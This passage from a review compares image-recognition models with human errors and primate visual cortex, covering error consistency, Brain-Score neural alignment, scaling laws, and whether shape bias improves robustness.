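The average combines two patterns. On 12 of the 17 sets, including pictures with low contrast, false colours, rotation or added noise, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred, or low-pass, images), accuracy and error consistency had an almost perfect positive correlation. On sketches, CLIP and a CNN trained on 940 million pictures were almost as consistent with people as people are with each other. They were among the first models to share more errors with people than with standard networks.

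Differences in accuracy may partly explain this split. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, so a better model moved closer to human accuracy and its cap rose. On the other 12, the models were more accurate than people, so a better model moved further from human accuracy and its cap fell. Klein and colleagues warn of this effect, in which a model looks less human only because it is more accurate. Repeating the analysis with their estimate of copied answers in place of kappa would be informative, but the split as published is weak evidence that models use a human strategy on sketches and a different one on noisy pictures.

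### More parameters, same mistakes

The 2021 results include several families of models that differ mainly in size or training data, which allows a more direct look at scale. Accuracy and kappa here are averages over the 17 sets:

| Models | What grew | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 14 million pictures | ViT-B to the larger ViT-L | 67% → 73% | 0.209 → 0.206 |
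| ResNets, ImageNet only | 18 layers to 152 | 52% → 58% | 0.201 → 0.190 |
| Self-supervised ResNet-50s (SimCLR) | Width, fourfold | 60% → 68% | 0.179 → 0.179 |
| ResNet-101s, 14 million pictures | Width, threefold | 67% → 68% | 0.252 → 0.204 |
| ResNet-50s | 1.3 million to 940 million pictures | 56% → 68% | 0.208 → 0.211 |

In each row, the larger model, or the one with more data, is more accurate, but its error consistency is not noticeably higher. The fourth row shows the largest drop in error consistency among three similar comparisons. In the other two, the wider network's error consistency was only about 0.01 lower.

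Differences this small may be noise. The original study gave no confidence intervals for kappa, so Klein and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded trials and recomputing the score. They found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but many of the differences between models are not statistically significant. In their simulations, the 95% interval for kappa between two observers was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. The table therefore gives no sign that size makes errors more human, nor does it show that size makes them less human.

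The evidence that training data matters is somewhat stronger. In a regression over all 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on more than ImageNet had significantly higher error consistency, and that transformers had a smaller but similar advantage over CNNs. The regression accounted for half of the variation. But it divided training data into only two groups, "ImageNet" and "more", and six of the 12 models in the second group came from one family of ResNets trained on 14 million pictures. Those six had an average error consistency of 0.233, higher than that of the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million. How that family was trained may matter more than the number of pictures.

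### CLIP and Noisy Student

Two models trained on similar amounts of data ended up at opposite ends of the ranking by kappa with people. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures labelled by another network, was by far the most accurate model on the altered pictures, at 83%. Its kappa was 0.169, about the same as AlexNet's 0.165, although AlexNet was only 43% accurate. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, was 71% accurate and had the highest kappa, 0.281.

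Unequal accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. Noisy Student's accuracies were closer to people's than ResNet-50's were, yet ResNet-50 had the higher kappa.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what made CLIP different. Noisy Student's result made the amount of data an unlikely explanation. Better labels were another possibility, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong by one estimate. To test this, the researchers used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels. It did no better than usual, even when the labels included CLIP's probabilities for every class. The caption task wasn't enough by itself either, because a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the altered sets. The researchers concluded that the caption task and the transformer design work in combination. This inference is reasonable but rests on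 very few models. The relabelling experiment also used only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from captions at CLIP's own scale.

### Why networks err alike

Nearly all the standard models tended to misclassify the same sketches, whether they were CNNs, vision transformers, self-supervised networks or adversarially trained ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same shortcuts, and that any sufficiently flexible network will find these shortcuts in ImageNet.

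They derived two predictions from this idea. A network should share fewer errors with a copy of itself trained on different pictures than with a different design trained on the same ones. It should also share fewer errors with a network too constrained to learn the same features, such as BagNet-9, which only sees small patches. The kappas with a standard ResNet-50 fit both predictions:

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
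|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer, same pictures | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same pictures | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The evidence for shared shortcuts is indirect. A network trained on stylised pictures should be far more accurate on stylised test pictures than a standard one, and that gap alone would lower kappa. BagNet's result on cue-conflict images also barely differs from the transformer's. The table shows only that training data affect which pictures a network misses, and doesn't identify a shortcut. Still, shared shortcuts would help explain the puzzling size comparisons. If errors depend mainly on which features predict the labels, training a bigger network on the same pictures wouldn't necessarily make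 its errors more human-like.

### More shape bias, fewer shared errors

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, tested whether shape bias and human-like errors go together. They compared a ResNet with vision transformers on cue-conflict images, and added two measures that keep some information about the kind of mistake. The first describes how an observer's errors are spread over the 16 true categories, such as many for bears and few for clocks. The second covers all 240 possible confusions, such as calling a car a truck. In each case the researchers compared a model's distribution of errors $p$ with the human distribution $q$ by the Jensen-Shannon distance:

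$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the two distributions and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Identical distributions have a distance of zero.

The transformers were more human-like than the ResNet by kappa and in which categories they misclassified, but the ResNet was closer to people in what it mistook objects for. A model can therefore misclassify the same objects as people do but confuse them with different things.

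Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned one ResNet and one transformer on ImageNet pictures with rotations, missing rectangles, blur, noise and distorted colours. The ResNet's shape bias rose, as Hermann and colleagues' work on augmentation would predict, but its error consistency with people fell significantly and its confusions became less like people's. The transformer's error consistency didn't change significantly.

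These results are compatible, because a network's shape bias can rise when it gives fewer texture answers, even if it gets no more pictures right. It is unclear whether that happened here, and the experiment involved only one network of each type. But the experiment does show that raising shape bias doesn't guarantee more human-like errors.

### Sorting pictures by how hard people find them

The 2021 averages mix mild alterations with severe ones. People may score almost perfectly at one step on a blur scale but have to guess at the same step on a contrast scale. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) placed every alteration on a single scale of difficulty for people, then reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets.

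They first converted human accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out scores near 100%. They then measured how far an altered condition lies from the unaltered pictures:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d-\bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's mean log-odds on the altered and unaltered pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on the unaltered ones. People's mean on unaltered pictures was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people are 75% correct in a condition, their log-odds are 1.10, so the condition's score is (1.10 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −3.7.

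A statistical clustering method divided the conditions into four groups by difficulty. In the "reference" group, people did about as well as on unaltered pictures. The "near" and "far" conditions were moderately and severely harder. In the "extreme" group, people did no better than chance, so Xu and colleagues excluded it from the comparison with models. The pattern of human errors was more closely related to difficulty than to the kind of alteration. The difference between conditions in the same group and conditions in different groups was 0.60 standard deviations when the researchers grouped them by difficulty, but only 0.16 when they grouped them by kind of alteration.

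The study covered 31 CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models (mostly versions of CLIP). Besides error consistency, the researchers measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers gave the same wrong label to pictures they both missed, also corrected for chance. They averaged the two measures and divided by the corresponding score between people, so a ratio of 1 means a model agreed with people as well as people agree with each other.

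The ranking of the families changed with difficulty:

| Human difficulty | Most human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and CNNs | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant in both rows. No model came close to the level of agreement between people. The reversal also qualifies the transformers' advantage in the 2021 regression, because that advantage came from pooling conditions in which different model families do well.

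Even when pictures are equally hard for people, models and people can differ in accuracy, which still limits how high kappa can go. CNNs' error consistency was close to zero on severely blurred and noisy pictures, but their poor accuracy could explain much of that. Misclassification agreement is less affected by accuracy because it ignores pictures that only one observer got wrong, and CNNs scored very low on it too. CNNs therefore do seem to make different kinds of errors from people on hard pictures.

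The reason vision-language models did well is less clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language steers them towards the confusions people make. But, as with shape bias, the effect of captions is hard to separate from the effect of having more data, because all the CNNs and most of the vision transformers learned from ImageNet alone. Testing image-only models trained on collections as large as CLIP's would help separate the two.

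### Newer and larger models

Many of the 2021 alterations are no longer unfamiliar to models, because today's models learn from the web, where noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. The team tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also collected 11,400 trials from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture instead of the 200 milliseconds of the earlier experiments.

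The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and won by a wide margin when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the object. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to 2021.

Data from Li and colleagues support the claim that large gains in accuracy haven't brought a general rise in error consistency (kappa) with people. Their conclusion that better performance now indicates less human-like vision goes further than the data support, because a model that is much more accurate than people must have a limited kappa with them, whatever strategy it uses.

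*More Accurate, Less Human*, published in August 2026, has the most recent results on large commercial models. The study tested 45 models on 80 of the 2018 silhouettes and compared their errors with those of the original ten people. Silhouettes suit this comparison because people and commercial models are about equally accurate on them. People averaged 72%, and most of the commercial models scored between 70% and 85%.

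Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them matched the average kappa between two people, 0.489. All four were large commercial systems. Their developers don't disclose the number of parameters, but the product names give a rough order of size within each generation:

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 0.292 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 79% | 0.395 |
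| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82% | 0.324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82% | 0.478 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 |

In the GPT-5 generation, larger models' errors were more like people's. GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5 were equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. The trend is weaker for Gemini 2.5 and absent for Claude 4.5. Newer OpenAI and Google models scored higher on similarity to human errors, but Claude's score rose sharply with Opus 4.6 and then fell below its initial level. CLIP, which had far less training than any of these models, scored 0.453.

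Eighty pictures are too few to trust most of these differences. Comparing each model with ten people reduces the noise from individual answers, but a handful of unusual silhouettes could still change a score considerably. Human scores also varied widely, with kappa ranging from 0.313 to 0.616 when the researchers compared each person with the other nine. Opus 4.7 falls inside that range, and a ResNet-50 with a classifier fitted to other silhouettes is barely inside it, at 0.315. A model below the human average of 0.489 may therefore be no more unusual than some of the people in the experiment.

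## Why does similarity to the primate brain stall as accuracy rises?

Two observers can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so neuroscientists also compare their internal activity. Neural alignment measures how well a model's internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in a primate's visual cortex. In the early 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons better. But Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that alignment has stayed at a similar level for ten years, and that models account for only about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) neurons.

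Not everyone expected this stall. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same internal description of the world, and speculated that brains arrive at it too. Mineault points out that if this were literally true, neuroscientists could get a better model of the visual cortex just by waiting for better AI.

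### From electrodes to a score

The usual measure of similarity to the primate brain is Brain-Score, which *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes. Researchers showed monkeys 2,560 pictures for 100 milliseconds each, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 168 sites in IT. Every picture had one object pasted onto a random natural background. A site's response to a picture is its average activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears.

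The researchers then run the same pictures through the model. No unit in the model corresponds to a particular neuron, so they look for a weighted sum of units that comes as close as possible to the neuron's responses. If $x_i$ is the list of unit activities for picture $i$ and $y_i$ is the neuron's response, one common method, ridge regression, picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

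The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with more units than there are pictures could match the responses perfectly by chance, and AlexNet's second-to-last layer has 4,096 units. The researchers also test the predictions on pictures not used for fitting. They fit the weights on 90% of the pictures and test on the other 10%, ten times with different splits. A site's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and an area's score is the median over its sites.

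Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses a standard correction:

$$\text{explained variance} = 100\times\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the predicted and recorded responses, meaning how well one half of the repeated measurements agrees with the other half. If $r$ is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the explained variance is 0.36/0.72, or 50%. Without the correction it would be 36%. Because the correction already accounts for noise in the recordings, noise alone does not explain the missing half of the variance in IT.

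Researchers fit new weights for each neuron and usually report the model's best-scoring layer. A high score means the information a neuron carries is available somewhere in the model in a simple form, whether or not the model uses it to name the object.

### The early rise

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared six models with recordings from two macaques. Three were deep CNNs, including AlexNet, and three were older designs based on what biologists knew about the visual pathway. The test pictures showed 49 objects from seven categories, such as cars, fruits and faces. Each object appeared in 40 pictures, at random sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds.

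The older models could not handle this much variation, and two that imitated the earliest stages of visual cortex could barely do the task. With the number of features and the amount of noise matched, the best CNNs separated the categories as well as the IT recordings did. Models that did well on the task also predicted the responses of individual IT sites well.

With six models, this was mainly a contrast between an old generation and a new one, and Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the CNNs worked by mechanisms like the brain's. The pattern held in a larger pool, where IT prediction correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.92. But Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the link was already weaker among the most accurate networks.

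### The trend turns

The 2023 study used ImageNet accuracy and IT scores for 104 models from the Brain-Score website. On all three of the site's sets of IT recordings, the most accurate networks predicted neural responses less well than some less accurate ones. In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues put the turning point at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. The share of neural variance that models explained rose with accuracy up to that point, reaching a maximum of about half, and then fell.

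They found a similar reversal in another kind of recording. Monkeys looked at a photograph many times, each time with their gaze on a different part of it, so the researchers could map which parts of the picture made the neurons fire. In 2025, they compared these recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library, all of which had finished training on ImageNet. Of these networks, 111, or 30%, were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, and four were more accurate. All four were from the EVA family. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

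Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that could explain the scores. Among the less accurate networks, alignment rose with accuracy and with the size of the training set. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they checked made a difference, including parameter count, number of layers, training data and the choice between CNN and transformer. They conclude that whatever drives superhuman accuracy has nothing to do with primate vision. Another possibility is that the more accurate networks' scores are so close together that most of the variation among them is noise.

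The 2025 paper's third comparison uses people instead of monkeys. It relies on maps of diagnostic regions that players drew in the online game ClickMe, and different players' maps agree well. For each picture, the researchers correlated the human map with the network's attribution map, which shows how sensitive the network is to small changes in each pixel. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest, capturing about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

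The ClickMe result is the most direct evidence that the networks' visual strategies have moved away from people's, but it depends on how the maps are drawn. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny pixel changes, which tends to produce cleaner maps. This may partly explain why an adversarially trained network gave the best match.

### Six hundred controlled models

Ready-made networks differ in architecture, data and training recipe at once. To avoid this, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks themselves for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They used several families of CNNs and vision transformers in different sizes, and trained them on anything from one picture per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet (over 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories).

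Their neural score is an average over four areas along the visual pathway: V1, V2, V4 and IT. Their behavioural score compares a model's pattern of confusions on 240 pictures with that of primates. To describe how the scores change with scale, they fitted a power law to the misalignment $L$, which is 1 minus the score:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the compute used in training, $\alpha$ sets how fast the misalignment shrinks, and $E$ is the part that no amount of compute would remove. With $C$ in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the fitted scores are

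$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behavioural}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

The neural curve levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural one has no ceiling below a perfect 1. These are the values the formulas give:

| Training compute (operations) | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.46 | 0.60 |
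| $10^{24}$ | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| $10^{32}$ | 0.48 | 0.90 |

"Perfect" behavioural alignment is very far off on this curve. A score of 0.5 requires $C^{-0.06}$ to equal 0.5/1.4, so $C$ is $2.8^{1/0.06}$, or about 28 million units, which is about $3\times10^{20}$ operations. For a score of 0.9, $C$ is $14^{1/0.06}$ units, or about $10^{32}$ operations, some 450 billion times as many. The figure for 0.9 is very rough because the exponent has only one significant digit. With the rest of the formula unchanged, an exponent of 0.065 would give about $4\times10^{30}$ operations, and 0.055 would give about $7\times10^{33}$. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

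The neural score's plateau is much closer to the data. At $3\times10^{20}$ operations, the formula gives 0.445, and ten times the compute adds only about one point. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same pattern when they trained ResNets with SimCLR instead of labels, so labelled training isn't the cause.

Training on more pictures increased similarity to the primate brain somewhat more than adding parameters did. The estimated best use of ten times the compute is to train on about five times as many pictures and double the network's size. The kind of picture mattered too. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the overall trend, and training on handwritten digits barely increased similarity.

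Some CNNs, including the ResNets, had fairly high neural scores before any training, so part of the score comes from the architecture rather than from any strategy the network learned.

### Decline or plateau?

Linsley and colleagues describe a decline in similarity as accuracy rises, while Gokce and Schrimpf describe a plateau. The recordings don't explain the difference, because the 2014 rise, the decline on Brain-Score and the plateau are all based at least partly on 168 IT sites, probably the same ones in the same two monkeys. That is a narrow base for a general claim about primate vision.

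Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their choice of models. Gokce and Schrimpf based their curves on networks trained on at most about 1.5 million pictures. When they trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, the scores were close to the curves' predictions. The networks that Linsley and colleagues tested include some first trained on far bigger collections of pictures and captions from the internet. If that kind of training makes a network less like the brain, Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled study couldn't have detected it. But their study did include networks past the turning point, since a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet. For those networks, they report that similarity levels off as accuracy rises.

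The two groups also drew their trend lines differently. Linsley and colleagues followed the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, so a few unusual networks can determine where the peak falls. On Brain-Score, the network at the turning point is VOneGRCNN-52e-full, a recurrent CNN designed to resemble the brain, with a first stage that imitates primary visual cortex. A leaderboard with such entries could have a peak at moderate accuracy even if the similarity of ordinary networks to the brain only levelled off.

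The power law has the opposite limitation, because with $A$ and $\alpha$ positive, the fitted score can only rise or flatten. A mild decline would therefore appear as a plateau. Averaging over areas could also flatten the curve, since V1 and V2 make up half of the average and gain little from scale, while IT gains more. The V1 and V2 scores also come from only 315 pictures of textures.

Even the comparisons that Linsley and colleagues single out are mostly ties. EVA-02 did as well as MobileNetV3, and in the 2023 study a large ResNet with 84.9% accuracy predicted the neurons about as well as a small ConvNeXt with 74.3%. The stall appears in both ready-made and controlled networks, so the evidence for it is strong. There is weaker evidence for a decline, which may occur only in some highly accurate networks.

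The apparent conflict over behaviour is easier to resolve, because the two groups measured different things. A network scores better on Gokce and Schrimpf's measure if it confuses a dog with a bear as often as people do, even if it relies on parts of the picture that no ClickMe player would highlight. Its confusions can therefore become more human-like while its ClickMe agreement falls.

### Have the networks found other strategies?

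Linsley and colleagues propose that networks have discovered features that are useful for classification but that primates don't use. The recordings with gaze maps give this some support. IT neurons responded most to faces, other objects and things that tend to accompany faces, while the units in the large ResNet that best matched those neurons responded strongly to the background. The researchers also found that networks trained to match ClickMe maps predicted IT better than any other network, without a new architecture, so features do seem to matter.

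*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested whether neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) can predict a model's units, as well as the reverse. If a model and IT carry the same information, prediction should work in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the experiment used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. The models explained about half of the variance in the neurons, but many of their units could not be predicted from IT. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

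Some of this asymmetry could arise because models have more units than experiments have recording sites. A model offers thousands of units from which to predict a neuron, whereas an experiment records a few hundred sites at most. Two monkeys have similar numbers of recorded sites. Muzellec and Kar did find that the number of features in a model affects the result. They also found that the units IT can predict are better at predicting behaviour, which would be harder to explain by the difference in numbers.

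These experiments show that networks learn many features that monkeys' brains apparently lack. These features could explain the stall only if they made up a growing share of what networks learn as accuracy rises, and a snapshot of current models can't establish that. In Ahlert and colleagues' comparison, agreement with human attention maps had no significant correlation with the neural scores. This weakens the most obvious evidence for a growing share, the ClickMe trend, because one would expect the two scores to move together if their declines had a common cause.

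A growing number of foreign features could still lower the score even if the layer contains everything needed to predict a neuron's responses. Researchers have a fixed number of pictures for fitting the weights, and the more of the layer's units are irrelevant to the neuron, the harder it is to estimate the right weights from those pictures.

### What a linear fit can hide

The models may differ in how brain-like they are without their scores differing. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* compared nine architectures with scans of people's brains. After training and fitting to the data, all nine performed equally well. The fit has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can compensate for many differences between networks. The study also used only 62 pictures, which makes it even harder to tell models apart.

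A more demanding test uses the model to control the neuron. Researchers fit a model to a neuron, then use it to alter a picture until the model predicts a particular firing rate. They show the picture to the monkey and check whether the neuron fires at that rate. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, Kempner Institute, 2026) describes series of pictures aimed at 11 different firing rates, some far outside a neuron's normal range. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting neurons differed on this test.

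*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary ResNet that was similar at predicting the neurons' responses to natural images. Pictures from the adversarially trained network changed the neurons' firing reliably and by the intended steps, while pictures from the ResNet had much weaker control. The adversarially trained network had mostly strengthened the contours of objects, such as the curve of a face, while the ResNet had mostly added texture that looked like fur. The standard neural score had missed this difference in visual strategy, which also shows up in cue-conflict tests.

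*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) makes the related point that, in earlier visual areas, models with similar scores needn't capture the same aspects of a neuron's response. In V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few most useful units could predict. A fit that can spread its weights over a whole layer hides such differences.

An overly generous fit would explain a plateau but not a decline, since such a fit should make models look alike. It also can't explain why the plateau is so low, because a flexible fit should, if anything, bring the models closer to 100%. Every model fails to predict half of the explainable variance. A simple linear map may be too restrictive for that half, or the models may lack something needed to predict it.

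Comparing one animal's brain with another's could show whether the stall comes from the models or from the method used to compare them with brains. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues for judging a model by the kind of mapping that works between two real brains, in both directions. If one monkey's IT sites could explain only half of the variance in another's by the same linear method, models would already be as good as the method allows. If they explained much more, the models would be missing something.

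One possible reason is that most image networks pass information in one direction only and lack the feedback found between brain areas. Most recordings also come from monkeys that are passively looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with two monkeys' IT responses to the same 1,320 pictures during passive viewing and during an active recognition task. The networks matched the responses less well in the active condition, although the researchers had expected a better match because the networks were trained on recognition. More training pictures wouldn't obviously add feedback to an architecture that lacks it.

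### More pictures

A weakness of the gaze-map recordings is that each monkey saw only 14 photographs. The monkeys looked at many positions within each one, which gave about 4,000 patches from one animal and 1,100 from the other, but patches of the same photograph are hardly independent. A few unusual photographs could therefore have shifted the scores. The 95 neurons also came from regions that respond especially to faces. But the stall also appears with 2,560 pictures on Brain-Score, so small picture sets can't be the whole explanation.

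In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared a much larger set of 162 networks, using 22,248 photographs and matching recordings from two macaques. They reduced each network to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a number, which might be high for all the animals or for everything red. They then checked how consistently each dimension recurs in the other networks and called the most consistent ones "universal".

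Networks whose dimensions were more universal tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. But universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or the number of parameters (0.08), and networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored no higher on universality than those trained on the standard one.

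This suggests an explanation for the stall. Networks with many different designs learn a shared core of features, and that core is the part that resembles the brain. Further accuracy comes mostly from features peculiar to each network, which don't help predict neurons. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had reported a similar shared core after examining more than 200,000 dimensions and comparing them with human brain responses. Mineault notes that a small shared core is compatible with the many unpredictable units that Muzellec and Kar found, because methods of this kind concentrate on the directions in which a network's activity varies most.

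The account is still incomplete because Mahner and colleagues' correlations of 0.74 and −0.04 both concern universality and don't determine how accuracy correlates with IT prediction. That relation could be anything from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. Plotting IT prediction against accuracy for the same 162 networks would directly test whether IT prediction stalls as accuracy rises, on nearly nine times as many pictures as Brain-Score uses.

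### Is the shared part texture?

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) argues that any core that networks and brains share is texture-like. It starts from the observation that better object recognition does not reliably bring better neural prediction. If the neural prediction score mostly reflects texture, a network could get better at recognising whole shapes without changing its score.

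Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested the same idea by recording the brain activity of 57 people with scalp electrodes (EEG) as they looked at pictures. The pictures were of three kinds: original photographs, the same objects without their backgrounds, and synthetic textures with the photographs' surface patterns but no recognisable object. People saw 200 pictures of each kind, and saw each picture 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time.

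For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how much the EEG responses differed, and did the same for the activity in five networks, from AlexNet to a vision transformer. They then tested how well the network differences predicted the EEG differences, using people and pictures left out of the fitting.

When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' features from the textures predicted the EEG almost as well as their features from the photographs. The objects were unrecognisable in the textures, so recognisable form added very little to the prediction. Prediction was best when people looked at the textures. This held for all five networks.

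The method may favour this result. The researchers made the textures by matching the statistics of VGG-19's responses, much as style transfer does. Such a picture preserves what a CNN detects in the original, so other networks are likely to respond to both in similar ways. The 22 EEG electrodes at the back of the head also pick up a mixture of signals from many visual areas, including early ones that respond to local pattern, so the experiment can't show that IT in particular represents texture as the networks do. People and networks may also differ in what they treat as texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Gram matrices of various CNNs with people's perception of textures and found the two misaligned.

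If Loke and colleagues are right, a high neural score is not evidence of a human-like preference for shape. They cite earlier work that found texture-like representations of objects in human visual cortex, even though people name cue-conflict images by shape about 96% of the time. Later stages of the brain may extract shape from the visual cortex's output, or people may rely on shape information that these neural recordings barely capture. In either case, a network could become more similar to the visual cortex without relying more on shape, as people do, to name objects.

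Mahner and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They asked people what the highest-scoring pictures on each dimension had in common. The most universal dimensions, which also predicted IT best, mostly grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food, and only a few grouped them by appearance alone. Both findings could be true, because texture is a strong cue to category. Fur nearly always means an animal, so a dimension that responds to fur would look like an "animal" dimension to anyone shown its top 64 photographs. Testing the universal dimensions on Loke's synthetic textures would show whether they respond to texture or meaning. If the "animal" dimension responded to a patch of fur with no animal in it, the shared core would be largely texture.

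## Do models with a more human-like strategy generalise better?

The main reason to want a human-like strategy is that it might help a model cope with unfamiliar pictures. The Stylized-ImageNet experiments of 2018 didn't settle whether it does. Training on both photographs and stylised pictures raised shape bias and robustness, but stylising the pictures changes more than a network's preference for shape. To test whether that preference itself helps, researchers have to change it separately.

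### Shape bias without robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using small ResNets and 20 ImageNet classes. They trained a standard network and several others that trained first on altered versions of the photographs, then on a mix of altered and unaltered ones. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain the results.

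One altered version consisted of edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that keep an object's contours and remove its texture. Another used stylised photographs, as in 2018. The researchers also stylised the edge maps, and in one version they blended these half and half with the original photographs, which brought some of the real texture back. They then tested the networks on 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost, and on 100 cue-conflict images. The shape biases below follow from their counts:

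| Training pictures | Names shape (of 100) | Names texture (of 100) | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

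Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. The blended network was the most robust, although only the standard network named the shape less often.

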